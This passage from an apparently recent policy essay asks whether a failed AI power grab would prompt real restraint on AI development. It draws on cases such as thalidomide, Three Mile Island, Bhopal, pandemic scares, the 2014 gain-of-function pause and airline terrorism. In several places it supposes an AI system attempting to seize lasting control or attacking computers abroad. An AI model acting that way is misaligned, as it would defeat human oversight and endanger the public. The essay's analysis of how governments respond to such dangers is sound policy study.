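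Kingdon described three streams in policymaking. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a matter for government, often because of an accident. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to support. A policy window opens when the three come together, and somebody then has to push a proposal through it. These people, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can be senators, officials, lobbyists or academics, and many have promoted the same idea for years.

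Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that the proposal usually has to exist beforehand because attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to work out a solution from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone can use them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The break-ins of 2026 fit that description well because they have three competing explanations.

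Kingdon's framework is better at explaining laws afterwards than at predicting them, because when no law passes, an analyst can always say that one stream was missing. But its claim that proposals come first can be tested. If it is right, laws passed after a scare should resemble proposals that predate the scare, even when they fit it badly.

### Which disasters change policy

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) to study which focusing events win attention and whether policy then changes. In his model, the attention an event receives depends on its press coverage, the deaths and damage it caused, how widely the damage spread, how many groups joined the debate, and those groups' attitudes to existing policy. He also examined congressional testimony to see what the attention was about.

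Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event covers potential harm as well as actual harm, so a near miss can qualify. But the public and policymakers have to learn of the event at almost the same time, which rules out cases like the Goldsboro bomb accident, whose danger stayed secret for decades.

Earthquakes changed policy far more often than hurricanes did. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, matches more than a dozen laws and programmes, most of them Californian, to particular earthquakes between 1933 and 1994. The only hurricane he could find with as much influence on state policy was Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. He explains this partly by the many engineers and seismologists who keep pressing for better protection from earthquakes, while the equivalent group for hurricanes was small. Big earthquakes also come without warning and often hit the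 same state. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, whereas protection from hurricanes relies more on unpopular limits on where people may build.

AI has a growing number of safety researchers who could fill the seismologists' role. But slowing AI development would be more like restricting where people can build than like strengthening a school.

### The drug Frances Kelsey held up

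In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. Under a 1938 law, Merrell could start selling the drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and ruled the application incomplete each time Merrell submitted it, which restarted the 60 days. Early in 1961 she read a British report linking the drug to nerve damage, and she asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors.

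In November 1961, a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 cases in the United States, where the drug company Merrell had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised trials.

Congress already had a drug bill before it, though the bill had grown out of a different complaint. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. His 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of it. Kefauver's staff then took Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which published it on 15 July. President Kennedy, who had given Kefauver little help until then, backed a stronger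 bill. Congress passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the *Post*'s story.

Companies now had to show through proper trials that a drug was effective. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval, instead of getting permission automatically when a reviewer was slow. The FDA applied the effectiveness requirement to drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Kefauver's patent proposal did not make it into the law.

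The main new requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The drug was unsafe, and since 1938 the law had required companies to show that their drugs were safe. Congress passed a version of the bill it already had, as Kingdon's account would suggest.

Kelsey had used the old law to keep the drug off the market, but the argument that the law had therefore worked gained little support. The country's protection had depended on Kelsey, a new employee, and a 60-day deadline, and photographs of European children showed the harm the drug would have done without her. In Dillon's terms, this was a vulnerable near miss.

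### What Three Mile Island changed

When the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, the public could compare it to a film, though not to a foreign disaster. *The China Syndrome*, about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. Around 140,000 people left the area after the accident. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) cites polls in which support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% the month before the accident to 46% a month after it, while opposition rose from 30% to 45%.

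President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who operated it. The regulator had already stopped issuing construction permits while it studied the accident. It then demanded better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans, and expanded a program begun in 1977 that kept its own inspectors at reactors.

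The electricity companies acted almost as fast. By December 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies and report privately to the chief executive of the company inspected. The companies had a strong reason to co-operate, because one more accident at the worst-run plant could have turned the public against all of them.

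AI developers might reason the same way after a failed power grab, but they would find it harder to open their work to one another because they compete for the same customers. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a regional monopoly and lost little by sharing what they knew. INPO also concentrated on running reactors safely and did not limit how many anyone built.

Congress was less willing to impose limits. In November 1979, a month after Kemeny's report, the House of Representatives voted 254 to 135 against a six-month ban on new construction permits. Kahn records that the ban would have affected eight plants at most. On the same day, the House voted to make the regulator report which reactors complied with its safety rules. In *After Disaster*, Birkland attributes the weak results to the accident's intangible effects and the already highly polarised politics of nuclear power.

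The decline in new US reactors began before the accident at Three Mile Island, though people often credit or blame the accident for ending construction because no company started another reactor for decades. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that regulation was already tightening and that companies had cancelled many planned reactors. Orders had dropped from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose. After the accident, companies still finished dozens of reactors that were under construction.

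The Three Mile Island accident probably made the nuclear industry's decline steeper and longer, because new safety requirements raised the cost of unfinished plants and further discouraged investors. It is a weak precedent for halting AI development because the nuclear industry was already losing orders, whereas a failed power grab would have to stop an industry that is growing quickly.

### Bhopal and the leak at Institute

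In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 2,000 people, though later estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. According to the National Academies, the company shut that part of the plant for several months and installed $5 million worth of safety equipment, including extra capacity for destroying methyl isocyanate.

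On 11 August 1985, a different toxic chemical, also used to make pesticides, leaked at Institute. Union Carbide's expensive safety fix had done little to prevent this leak. *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996) reports that more than 150 people needed medical attention, and that the company had not told the local authorities because it did not expect the gas to leave the site.

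Campaigners wanted companies to disclose their chemicals long before Bhopal. In the late 1970s, states began giving workers a right to know what they were handling, and Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, counted about 23 states that had extended the right to people living nearby. Congress was also already working on a bill to renew Superfund, the law that pays for cleaning up toxic waste, so supporters in Congress could attach the idea to that bill.

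Congressmen Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski proposed making companies publicly report their emissions of the most dangerous chemicals. Industry and the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the disclosure rules. The House adopted the proposal by 212 votes to 211 on 10 December 1985. *Superfund* (1985), from the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard for that year, linked the demand for such laws to the outcry over Bhopal. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal and 14 months after the leak at Institute.

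It is hard to know how much the smaller leak contributed. EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA* credits both events, while Wolf says Bhopal finally pushed Congress to act. Ordinary chemical accidents had not been enough, even though an EPA study that Montgomery cites had found 6,928 accidental releases in the United States, which together killed 138 people. But the House was so evenly divided that a new leak at Bhopal's sister plant four months before the vote could easily have changed the outcome.

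The 1986 act, passed in response to Bhopal, was mainly about preparing for chemical accidents. It required local committees to plan for emergencies, though Congress gave them no money, and it required companies to report spills immediately. It did not require companies to make accidents less likely. While the bill was still in Congress, Montgomery complained that the federal government was planning its response to accidents and doing nothing directly to prevent them. Congress took up prevention in 1990, after more deadly explosions.

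The act's most powerful section required large manufacturers to report every year how much of some 320 toxic chemicals they released in the normal course of business, and required the EPA to put the figures in a public database. The section did not require companies to pollute less, but few wanted to be listed among the largest polluters. In 1988 the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. Wolf considers the act one of the most significant environmental laws in decades.

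So disclosure can lead to restraint, but here it did so because anyone could look up a company's figures. Californians cannot ask to see the incident reports that AI developers must file under SB 53.

### Older proposals and other people's disasters

The drug law and the right-to-know law both support Kingdon's claim that proposals come first. The drug law followed a scare about safety but set a rule about whether drugs worked, and the right-to-know law followed a poisonous leak but created a register of everyday pollution. After a failed AI power grab, legislators would probably also take up an existing bill, perhaps one introduced after the break-ins of 2026. If the best-prepared bill was about incident reports or children's use of chatbots, it might pass because of the scare and do nothing to restrict the development of more powerful models.

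The drug scare and the accidents helped some proposals more than others. In each case, some of the most restrictive ideas failed. Kefauver lost his patent proposal, the House rejected a pause in nuclear construction, and Congress put off rules to prevent chemical accidents. However, Congress did require companies to prove that their drugs worked, which was strict and expensive.

In both cases that led to major acts of Congress, a real disaster had happened abroad, so Americans could look at Europe or Bhopal and see what they had escaped. Birkland similarly links two of California's 1986 earthquake laws to the Mexico City earthquake of the year before. For Three Mile Island, the only comparison was a film, and Congress did less in response. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the experiments in which visible damage made people take a near miss more seriously. No country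 has suffered a successful AI power grab, so a failed one would be more like Three Mile Island than Kelsey's thalidomide case.

### The accidents that changed little

One objection is that these cases are famous because laws followed them. Birkland's work on hurricanes partly answers it, since he looked for policy changes and found few. His *Lessons of Disaster* lists 15 federal laws on natural hazards from 1950 to 2004, but much of that legislation paid for relief. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the government's main programme for reducing future damage spent less than 2% as much as general disaster relief. Birkland's lists also start with laws and work backwards to the events behind them, so they cannot show what share of disasters leads to legislation.

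Kahn started with the events. He examined 15 votes in the House that followed five environmental disasters. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had picked out all of them as important and had recorded which side it favoured. Counting the results gives this:

| Disaster | Votes | Won by the environmental side |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal (toxic waste, 1978) | 3 | 3 |
| Three Mile Island (1979) | 4 | 1 |
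| Bhopal (1984) | 1 | 1 |
| Chernobyl (1986) | 3 | 0 |
| Exxon Valdez (oil spill, 1989) | 4 | 3 |

Environmentalists won eight of the 15 votes, four of them by defeating attempts to weaken the rules. They won seven of the eight votes on waste, chemicals and oil but only one of the seven on nuclear power, and that one only required the regulator to produce a report. The count probably understates how responsive Congress was, because the League leaves out most measures that nearly everyone supports. After the Exxon Valdez spill, for example, the House passed its oil-spill bill by 375 to five, ending a deadlock that had lasted since 1975.

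Kahn also compared representatives' votes on disaster-linked bills with their votes on other environmental bills in the same year. On average, they were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on a disaster-linked bill. He thinks this is mainly because committed environmentalists used the disasters to propose bolder measures. Most of the difference disappeared when he allowed for the sponsor's voting record. Representatives were also slightly more likely to miss votes on disaster-linked bills, as one would expect of politicians trying to avoid blame. The pressure on them eased within a decade. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in the Congress of 1979–80 and three times in that of 1987–88.

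All five disasters were famous, however, so even Kahn's sample leaves out near misses that never became well known. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, for example, led to no law. Institute itself offers a closer comparison.

On 28 August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at the same plant, which by then belonged to Bayer CropScience, and killed two workers. ISHN's *Déjà vu* reports that the explosion happened within 80 feet of a tank holding more than 13,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had leaked at Bhopal. The vessel flew into the surrounding equipment. EHS Today's *CSB* (2011) reports that, according to investigators, if the vessel had gone in another direction, pieces of it could have hit the pipes on top of the tank and perhaps released the gas.

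This near miss had much in common with the successful cases. Bhopal had already shown how deadly the gas was, and there was a proposal from the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In January 2011 the board urged West Virginia to help the local health department set up a programme to prevent chemical accidents, with independent oversight of the plants. Three years later, Government Technology reported that the idea had "gone nowhere". The state had not provided the legal authority or the county the money, and county officials seldom mentioned the recommendation. Congress had paid for a $575,000 study of whether the plant could store less of the chemical.

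The danger shrank, but not because of a new law. Bayer cut its stock of methyl isocyanate after the explosion and gave up making it at Institute in 2011. By then, the company had agreed with the EPA to phase out one of the pesticides that depended on the chemical, and residents had sued to stop production from restarting.

The proposal lacked an officeholder like Kefauver who wanted it and could use the explosion to get it passed. In January 2014 a chemical leaked from a different company's storage tank into the river that supplied the valley's drinking water, leaving 300,000 people without usable water. The state legislature passed a law on storage tanks within about two months.

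## Pandemic scares: preparing for the danger or stopping its cause

Passing a law is only the fourth step of the hopeful argument. The fifth is that the new rules limit the dangerous activity itself, but many rules that follow a scare only help people cope with the next one. Pandemic scares are a useful test of this step because governments have had several over the past 50 years and have responded in both ways.

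### Sirens and water levels

If a dam above a town has a 2% chance of breaking each year, and a break would kill 500 people, the town can expect an average of 10 deaths a year. The town could improve its preparedness by installing sirens that halve the number of people a break would kill, which would lower the average to five. The dam's owner could instead exercise restraint by keeping the water low enough to halve the chance of a break, which would also lower the average to five.

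Sirens and lower water look equally good by this calculation, but they can fail in different ways. An owner who knows about the sirens may feel free to fill the reservoir higher, and if that doubles the chance of a break to 4%, the average is back to 10. Keeping the water low costs the owner money every year, so he will keep pressing to raise it. Sirens also help only if people can escape the flood. Similarly, preparedness for an AI power grab would have to stop it before it succeeded, because there might be no way to recover once an AI system had gained lasting control.

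Governments have less choice between preparing for the danger and stopping its cause when the danger is a disease, as most diseases arise naturally. New strains of flu can emerge in wild birds without anyone deciding to create them, so a government that stockpiles vaccine hasn't necessarily avoided a harder decision. But people control some causes of pandemics, including the wild animal trade and experiments on dangerous viruses.

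### The pandemic that never came

In early 1976, 13 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and about 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks. The flu never spread beyond Fort Dix, but some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the campaign on 16 December. Researchers later counted 532 vaccinated people with the syndrome, 32 of whom died. They estimated that the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated,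 or about 450 in all.

The next administration asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a public health scholar, to work out what had gone wrong. Their book *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) accepts that officials had to take the virus seriously, but criticises them for deciding too much at once. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone. Officials never settled what evidence would make them reconsider, so the plan went ahead even though there were no new outbreaks that summer. The experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from about 2% to 20%, but nobody gave the president a number.

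David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), had pushed for the campaign and lost his job over it. If he had advised waiting, he would probably have kept his job, since no pandemic came. A politician who halted AI development after a failed power grab would run a similar risk if nothing further happened. Neustadt and Fineberg's remedy would be to act in stages and announce at the start what evidence would justify extending or ending the halt.

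### Learning from SARS and MERS

SARS, a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, spread from southern China in late 2002 and reached more than two dozen countries. About 8,100 people caught it and 774 died before isolation and quarantine stopped it in July 2003. It was a near miss for the rest of the world because a more contagious virus could have killed millions.

China had concealed the outbreak for months. This didn't break the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting disease, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had been working on a revision since 1995 and adopted one in May 2005. Countries now have 24 hours to report any event that might become an international emergency. They also had to improve their laboratories and disease surveillance by 2012, but in 2014 only about a third said they had done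 so.

The revised regulations do nothing about how new viruses reach people. China briefly tried to limit this by banning much of its trade in wild animals in the spring of 2003. In August, it lifted the ban for 54 species raised on farms, including the civet, the animal most closely linked to SARS. It did not impose a broad ban on eating wild land animals until February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

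South Korea's scare came in 2015, when a traveller came home with MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where the disease was spreading, and one patient infected 82 people in a crowded emergency department. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38 of them. Afterwards, parliament required the health ministry to publish where infected people had been, and regulators gained the power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency.

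South Korea soon used its power to approve tests quickly. On 27 January 2020, when the country had only four known cases of COVID-19, officials called in about 20 companies and promised fast approval for a test. They approved the first one eight days later. Reuters reported that in December 2019 the country's disease agency had rehearsed its response to a mysterious pneumonia from China. South Korea ended 2020 with about 17 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States. Taiwan, which had set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, had seven deaths in total that year.

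But an earlier scare did not guarantee a good response. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and the country founded a national public health agency in 2004, yet about 400 Canadians per million died of COVID-19 in 2020. Canada's auditor general found that the agency's early-warning network had not issued an alert about the new virus. China had built an online system after SARS so that hospitals could report unusual infections straight to Beijing, but *The New York Times* found that officials in Wuhan had kept early cases out of it.

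Some countries also did well without such a scare. New Zealand had no SARS epidemic and lost only 25 people to COVID-19 in 2020, helped by its remoteness and closed borders. Formal preparedness made little difference. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, but both fared badly. The earlier outbreaks probably helped South Korea and Taiwan, where officials had recent experience of an outbreak and had used their new powers or practised using them.

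### Panic and neglect

Preparedness also declines over time. In 2017 a working group convened by the World Bank described a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the United States raised its main emergency grant to state and local health departments to $940 million a year. By 2020, according to the campaign group Trust for America's Health, the grant had fallen to $675 million. A similar programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million, a cut of nearly half before adjusting for inflation.

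In between, Congress approved emergency money whenever a disease was in the news. It provided about $7.7 billion for pandemic flu in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. This money arrives after an outbreak has begun, too late to fund the people who should have been watching for it. Voters are partly responsible, because they tend to reward relief more than prevention.

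The cycle has continued since COVID-19. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never provided most of it. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. A new Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

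### An agreement that binds nobody yet

COVID-19 was a disaster, not a near miss. Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, cites official figures of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. If even a disaster of that size led mainly to preparedness, a near miss probably wouldn't lead to more effort to stop the cause of the danger.

The main international response has been the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly, and would give them fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

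Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, in May 2026. The next month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish what the world had started. Talks in September ended without consensus on several points, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The United States will not be a party to the agreement because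 it has left WHO.

A finished annex would speed up vaccines but would do little to make pandemics rarer. The Agreement contains some duties to prevent outbreaks, but they leave governments a lot of discretion. Chatham House says the Agreement's provisions on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding are missing or non-binding. Chatham House blames the poor international response to COVID-19 on a weak WHO, disputes over where the virus came from, and governments' readiness to blame each other. A failed AI power grab could easily lead to the same kind of dispute if a company in one country owned the system and it had attacked computers in another.

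### The mishaps of 2014

The clearest case of restraint followed a series of mistakes that made nobody ill. In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because one of its laboratories had not killed the bacteria properly before passing them on. On 1 July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. Ten days later, the CDC admitted that it had accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with a deadly strain and sent it to another laboratory.

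None of these mistakes involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The dispute was about a small part of that research, in which scientists study how a pathogen might evolve by making it more dangerous. In 2011 two teams had announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year, then resumed them.

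Three days after the CDC's admission about bird flu, a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly weighed the risks. If leading laboratories could mishandle anthrax and smallpox, they could also lose control of a virus that scientists had deliberately made more contagious. On 17 October the White House did roughly what the group wanted, so a scare had again helped an older proposal that dealt with a different danger.

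### What the pause covered

The U.S. government stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It said it chose these viruses because they spread easily by the respiratory route and could cause pandemics (U.S. Government, 2014). It also stopped contract research of this kind that was already under way, but only asked researchers with grants to pause theirs.

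The exemptions were broad. Scientists could still study natural viruses and track flu outbreaks, as long as they didn't expect the work to make a virus more dangerous. They could work with isolated genes or computer models, and with any pathogen other than the three named. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might be affected. *The New York Times* later reported that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for 10 of them. About 11 projects therefore stayed stopped, so the restraint was real but very small in scale.

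Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news", but Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that it surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that the pause had interrupted his attempt to adapt MERS to mice, which he needed to test treatments. Other virologists argued that they already worked under strict safeguards and that pausing the research made the world less prepared, because the work would help it spot the next pandemic.

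The two camps disagreed widely about the risk. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated in 2014 that each year of work on such a flu virus in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that with his laboratory's safeguards, the virus could be expected to escape and spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Past accidents were a poor guide to who was right because most had happened in laboratories with weaker precautions. AI developers and their critics would have a similar argument after a failed power grab, with even less experience to draw on.

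Critics of the research complained that the pause was too weak. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH continued to fund gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology while the pause was in force. NIH has maintained that this work did not meet the definition in its rules. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that the effect of a narrow rule depends heavily on how the agency interprets it.

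### From a pause to a ban

The U.S. Government (2014) had planned to finish its review and adopt a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took 38 months. In December 2017 the health department introduced a framework under which a panel would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some scientists were relieved and planned to resume their experiments. According to Britschgi, the panel reviewed only a handful of projects and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

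COVID-19 revived the issue, although nobody has established whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes new rules in May 2024 to the pandemic and to worries about American-funded studies in Wuhan. The rules required special review for more kinds of experiment, but were narrower than an earlier proposal. They covered only federally funded research, and funding agencies still decided which projects needed the stricter review.

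The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had written a new policy. It also ended federal funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern". Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

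The order was strict, but the agency that had funded the research had to carry it out. In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. Even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list, because it included bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public and almost no viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long campaigned against the research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report the most dangerous projects. The White House also missed its own 2 September deadline for the new policy.

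The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research is likely to produce one of seven results and that result could seriously harm society. The seven include making a pathogen spread more easily, infect new species or resist vaccines. A new independent panel must review research that might produce such a result, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

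The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the ban's categories were so broad that they would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls, worried that agencies could apply the wording too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Agencies had until 17 November to tell institutions how to comply. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised researchers to watch for NIH's guidance. The projects NIH has flagged remain paused until it issues that guidance.

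### Why a mishap was enough

The 2014 mishaps hurt nobody, yet they led to more restraint than the fatal explosion at the Institute chemical plant in 2008. One reason is that the federal government funded the research. It could stop an experiment by withholding the money, without a new law, and the pause took effect the day the White House announced it.

The pause also harmed few people's interests. It affected a couple of dozen research teams at most, and no large company depended on making flu more contagious. Politicians who want to avoid blame risk little by making such a decision, especially when respected scientists are asking for it.

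As with this research, only a few organisations do the most dangerous work in AI, so a government would know whom to stop. But private investors and customers pay for most AI development, so a government could not halt it by cancelling a grant. It could refuse to buy a developer's products, but it would probably need a law to stop the work. It would have to pass that law over the objections of companies with far more to lose than a university laboratory.

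In virology, the restrictions depend largely on who funds the research. The 2014 pause encouraged researchers without federal funding to join but did not require them to. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* notes that the 2025 order told agencies to develop a strategy for research without federal funding. According to the 2026 policy, however, stopping all of that research would take further legislation. Twelve years after the mishaps, the ban still does not cover companies that take no federal money. It also excludes purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

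Another advantage of the pause, which legislators could copy, was that it was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Every delay kept the experiments stopped, so scientists who wanted to resume had a reason to help finish the review. By contrast, countries have no obligations under the Pandemic Agreement until they agree on the annex, so delay postpones those obligations. If a government responded to a failed AI power grab by halting AI training until it had approved new safety rules, developers would want the rules agreed quickly, but they would also have a strong reason to lobby for weak ones.

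## Failed attacks and failed coups

Unlike the laboratory mishaps of 2014, a failed AI power grab would be deliberate, at least on the part of the AI system. People might take a hostile attempt more seriously than a mistake, because whoever made it may try again. Terrorist plots and coups are the nearest human equivalents, and enough of them have failed that we can see how governments tend to respond.

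### Plots before September 2001

On 26 February 1993 a bomb in a van exploded in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who planted it, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. The FBI traced the van within days and arrested the man who had rented it. In June it broke up a plot to bomb other New York landmarks, including the Holland and Lincoln tunnels. Courts eventually convicted Yousef and several others.

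The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* argues that this success helped to hide the danger. A trial decides whether the defendants are guilty, and then the case is closed. Nobody involved has the job of asking whether worse attacks are coming. Some of the evidence led to a training camp on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, but the trials did not draw public attention to Osama bin Laden's network. The lasting image was of the man who wanted his deposit back. After a failed AI power grab, the public might likewise consider the case closed once the developer had deleted the model.

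Yousef had fled abroad. In January 1995 a fire in a Manila apartment led investigators to his next plan, code-named Bojinka, to blow up a dozen American airliners over the Pacific at almost the same time. He had already killed a passenger with a small test bomb on a Philippine airliner. Jane Garvey, who later ran the FAA, told the commission that the agency immediately ordered extra security for American airlines in that part of the world. She said the threat also persuaded the agency's analysts that the danger inside the United States had grown (Garvey, 2003, *Statement of Jane Garvey*).

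The next big push for domestic security followed an accident that many people suspected was a bombing. In July 1996 TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Five weeks later President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, whose main security proposals dealt with screening for explosives. Investigators eventually concluded that a fuel tank had exploded. The suspected attack seems to have done more for domestic security than a real plot against 12 airliners, though that may be due more to the deaths than to the suspicion of a bomb.

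The airlines resisted the more expensive proposals. Their trade association objected to matching every checked bag with a passenger on board, because removing a bag would delay the flight, and FlightGlobal reports that the association prevailed on domestic routes. The FAA had wanted stricter background checks on airport workers since 1992 but found too little support in the industry or Congress. By September 2001, the FAA had carried out 24 of the 27 security recommendations the White House commission had assigned it. But it still considered bombs the gravest threat to airliners, according to *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here’s how terrorist attacks transformed airport security* (Yamat, 2026), and the September 11 hijackers used small knives.

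An earlier near miss contributed to a much bigger change. In March 1972 a dog found a bomb on an airliner at New York's JFK airport 12 minutes before it was due to explode. This led immediately to a programme of bomb-sniffing dogs. After two violent hijackings that autumn, the FAA ordered airlines to screen all passengers and their carry-on bags from the start of 1973, according to a timeline by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Airports still screen everyone, and Garvey says domestic hijackings never returned to their earlier level.

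### Shoes, liquids and underwear

Congress created the TSA two months after the attacks of September 2001. Over the next eight years, three failed attacks on airliners each led to a measure against the method the attackers had used.

On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The next day the FAA told airlines to begin random shoe inspections. On 10 August 2006 British authorities announced that they had stopped a plot to destroy seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives hidden in drink bottles. The TSA banned nearly all liquids from cabin bags and required passengers to remove their shoes, although this plot did not involve shoes. Six weeks later it relaxed the liquids ban to allow small containers.

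On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear on a flight approaching Detroit. The bomb failed, but it started a fire and badly burned him. By March 2010, the TSA had raised the number of body scanners it planned to buy from 878 to 1,800. Lord (2010) testified for Congress's audit office, in *Aviation Security*, that it was unclear whether a scanner would have detected the bomb. The TSA had not weighed the scanners' costs against their benefits, and staffing the additional machines could cost up to $2.4 billion over the machines' working life. But the agency could propose scanners at once because it had been testing them before the attack.

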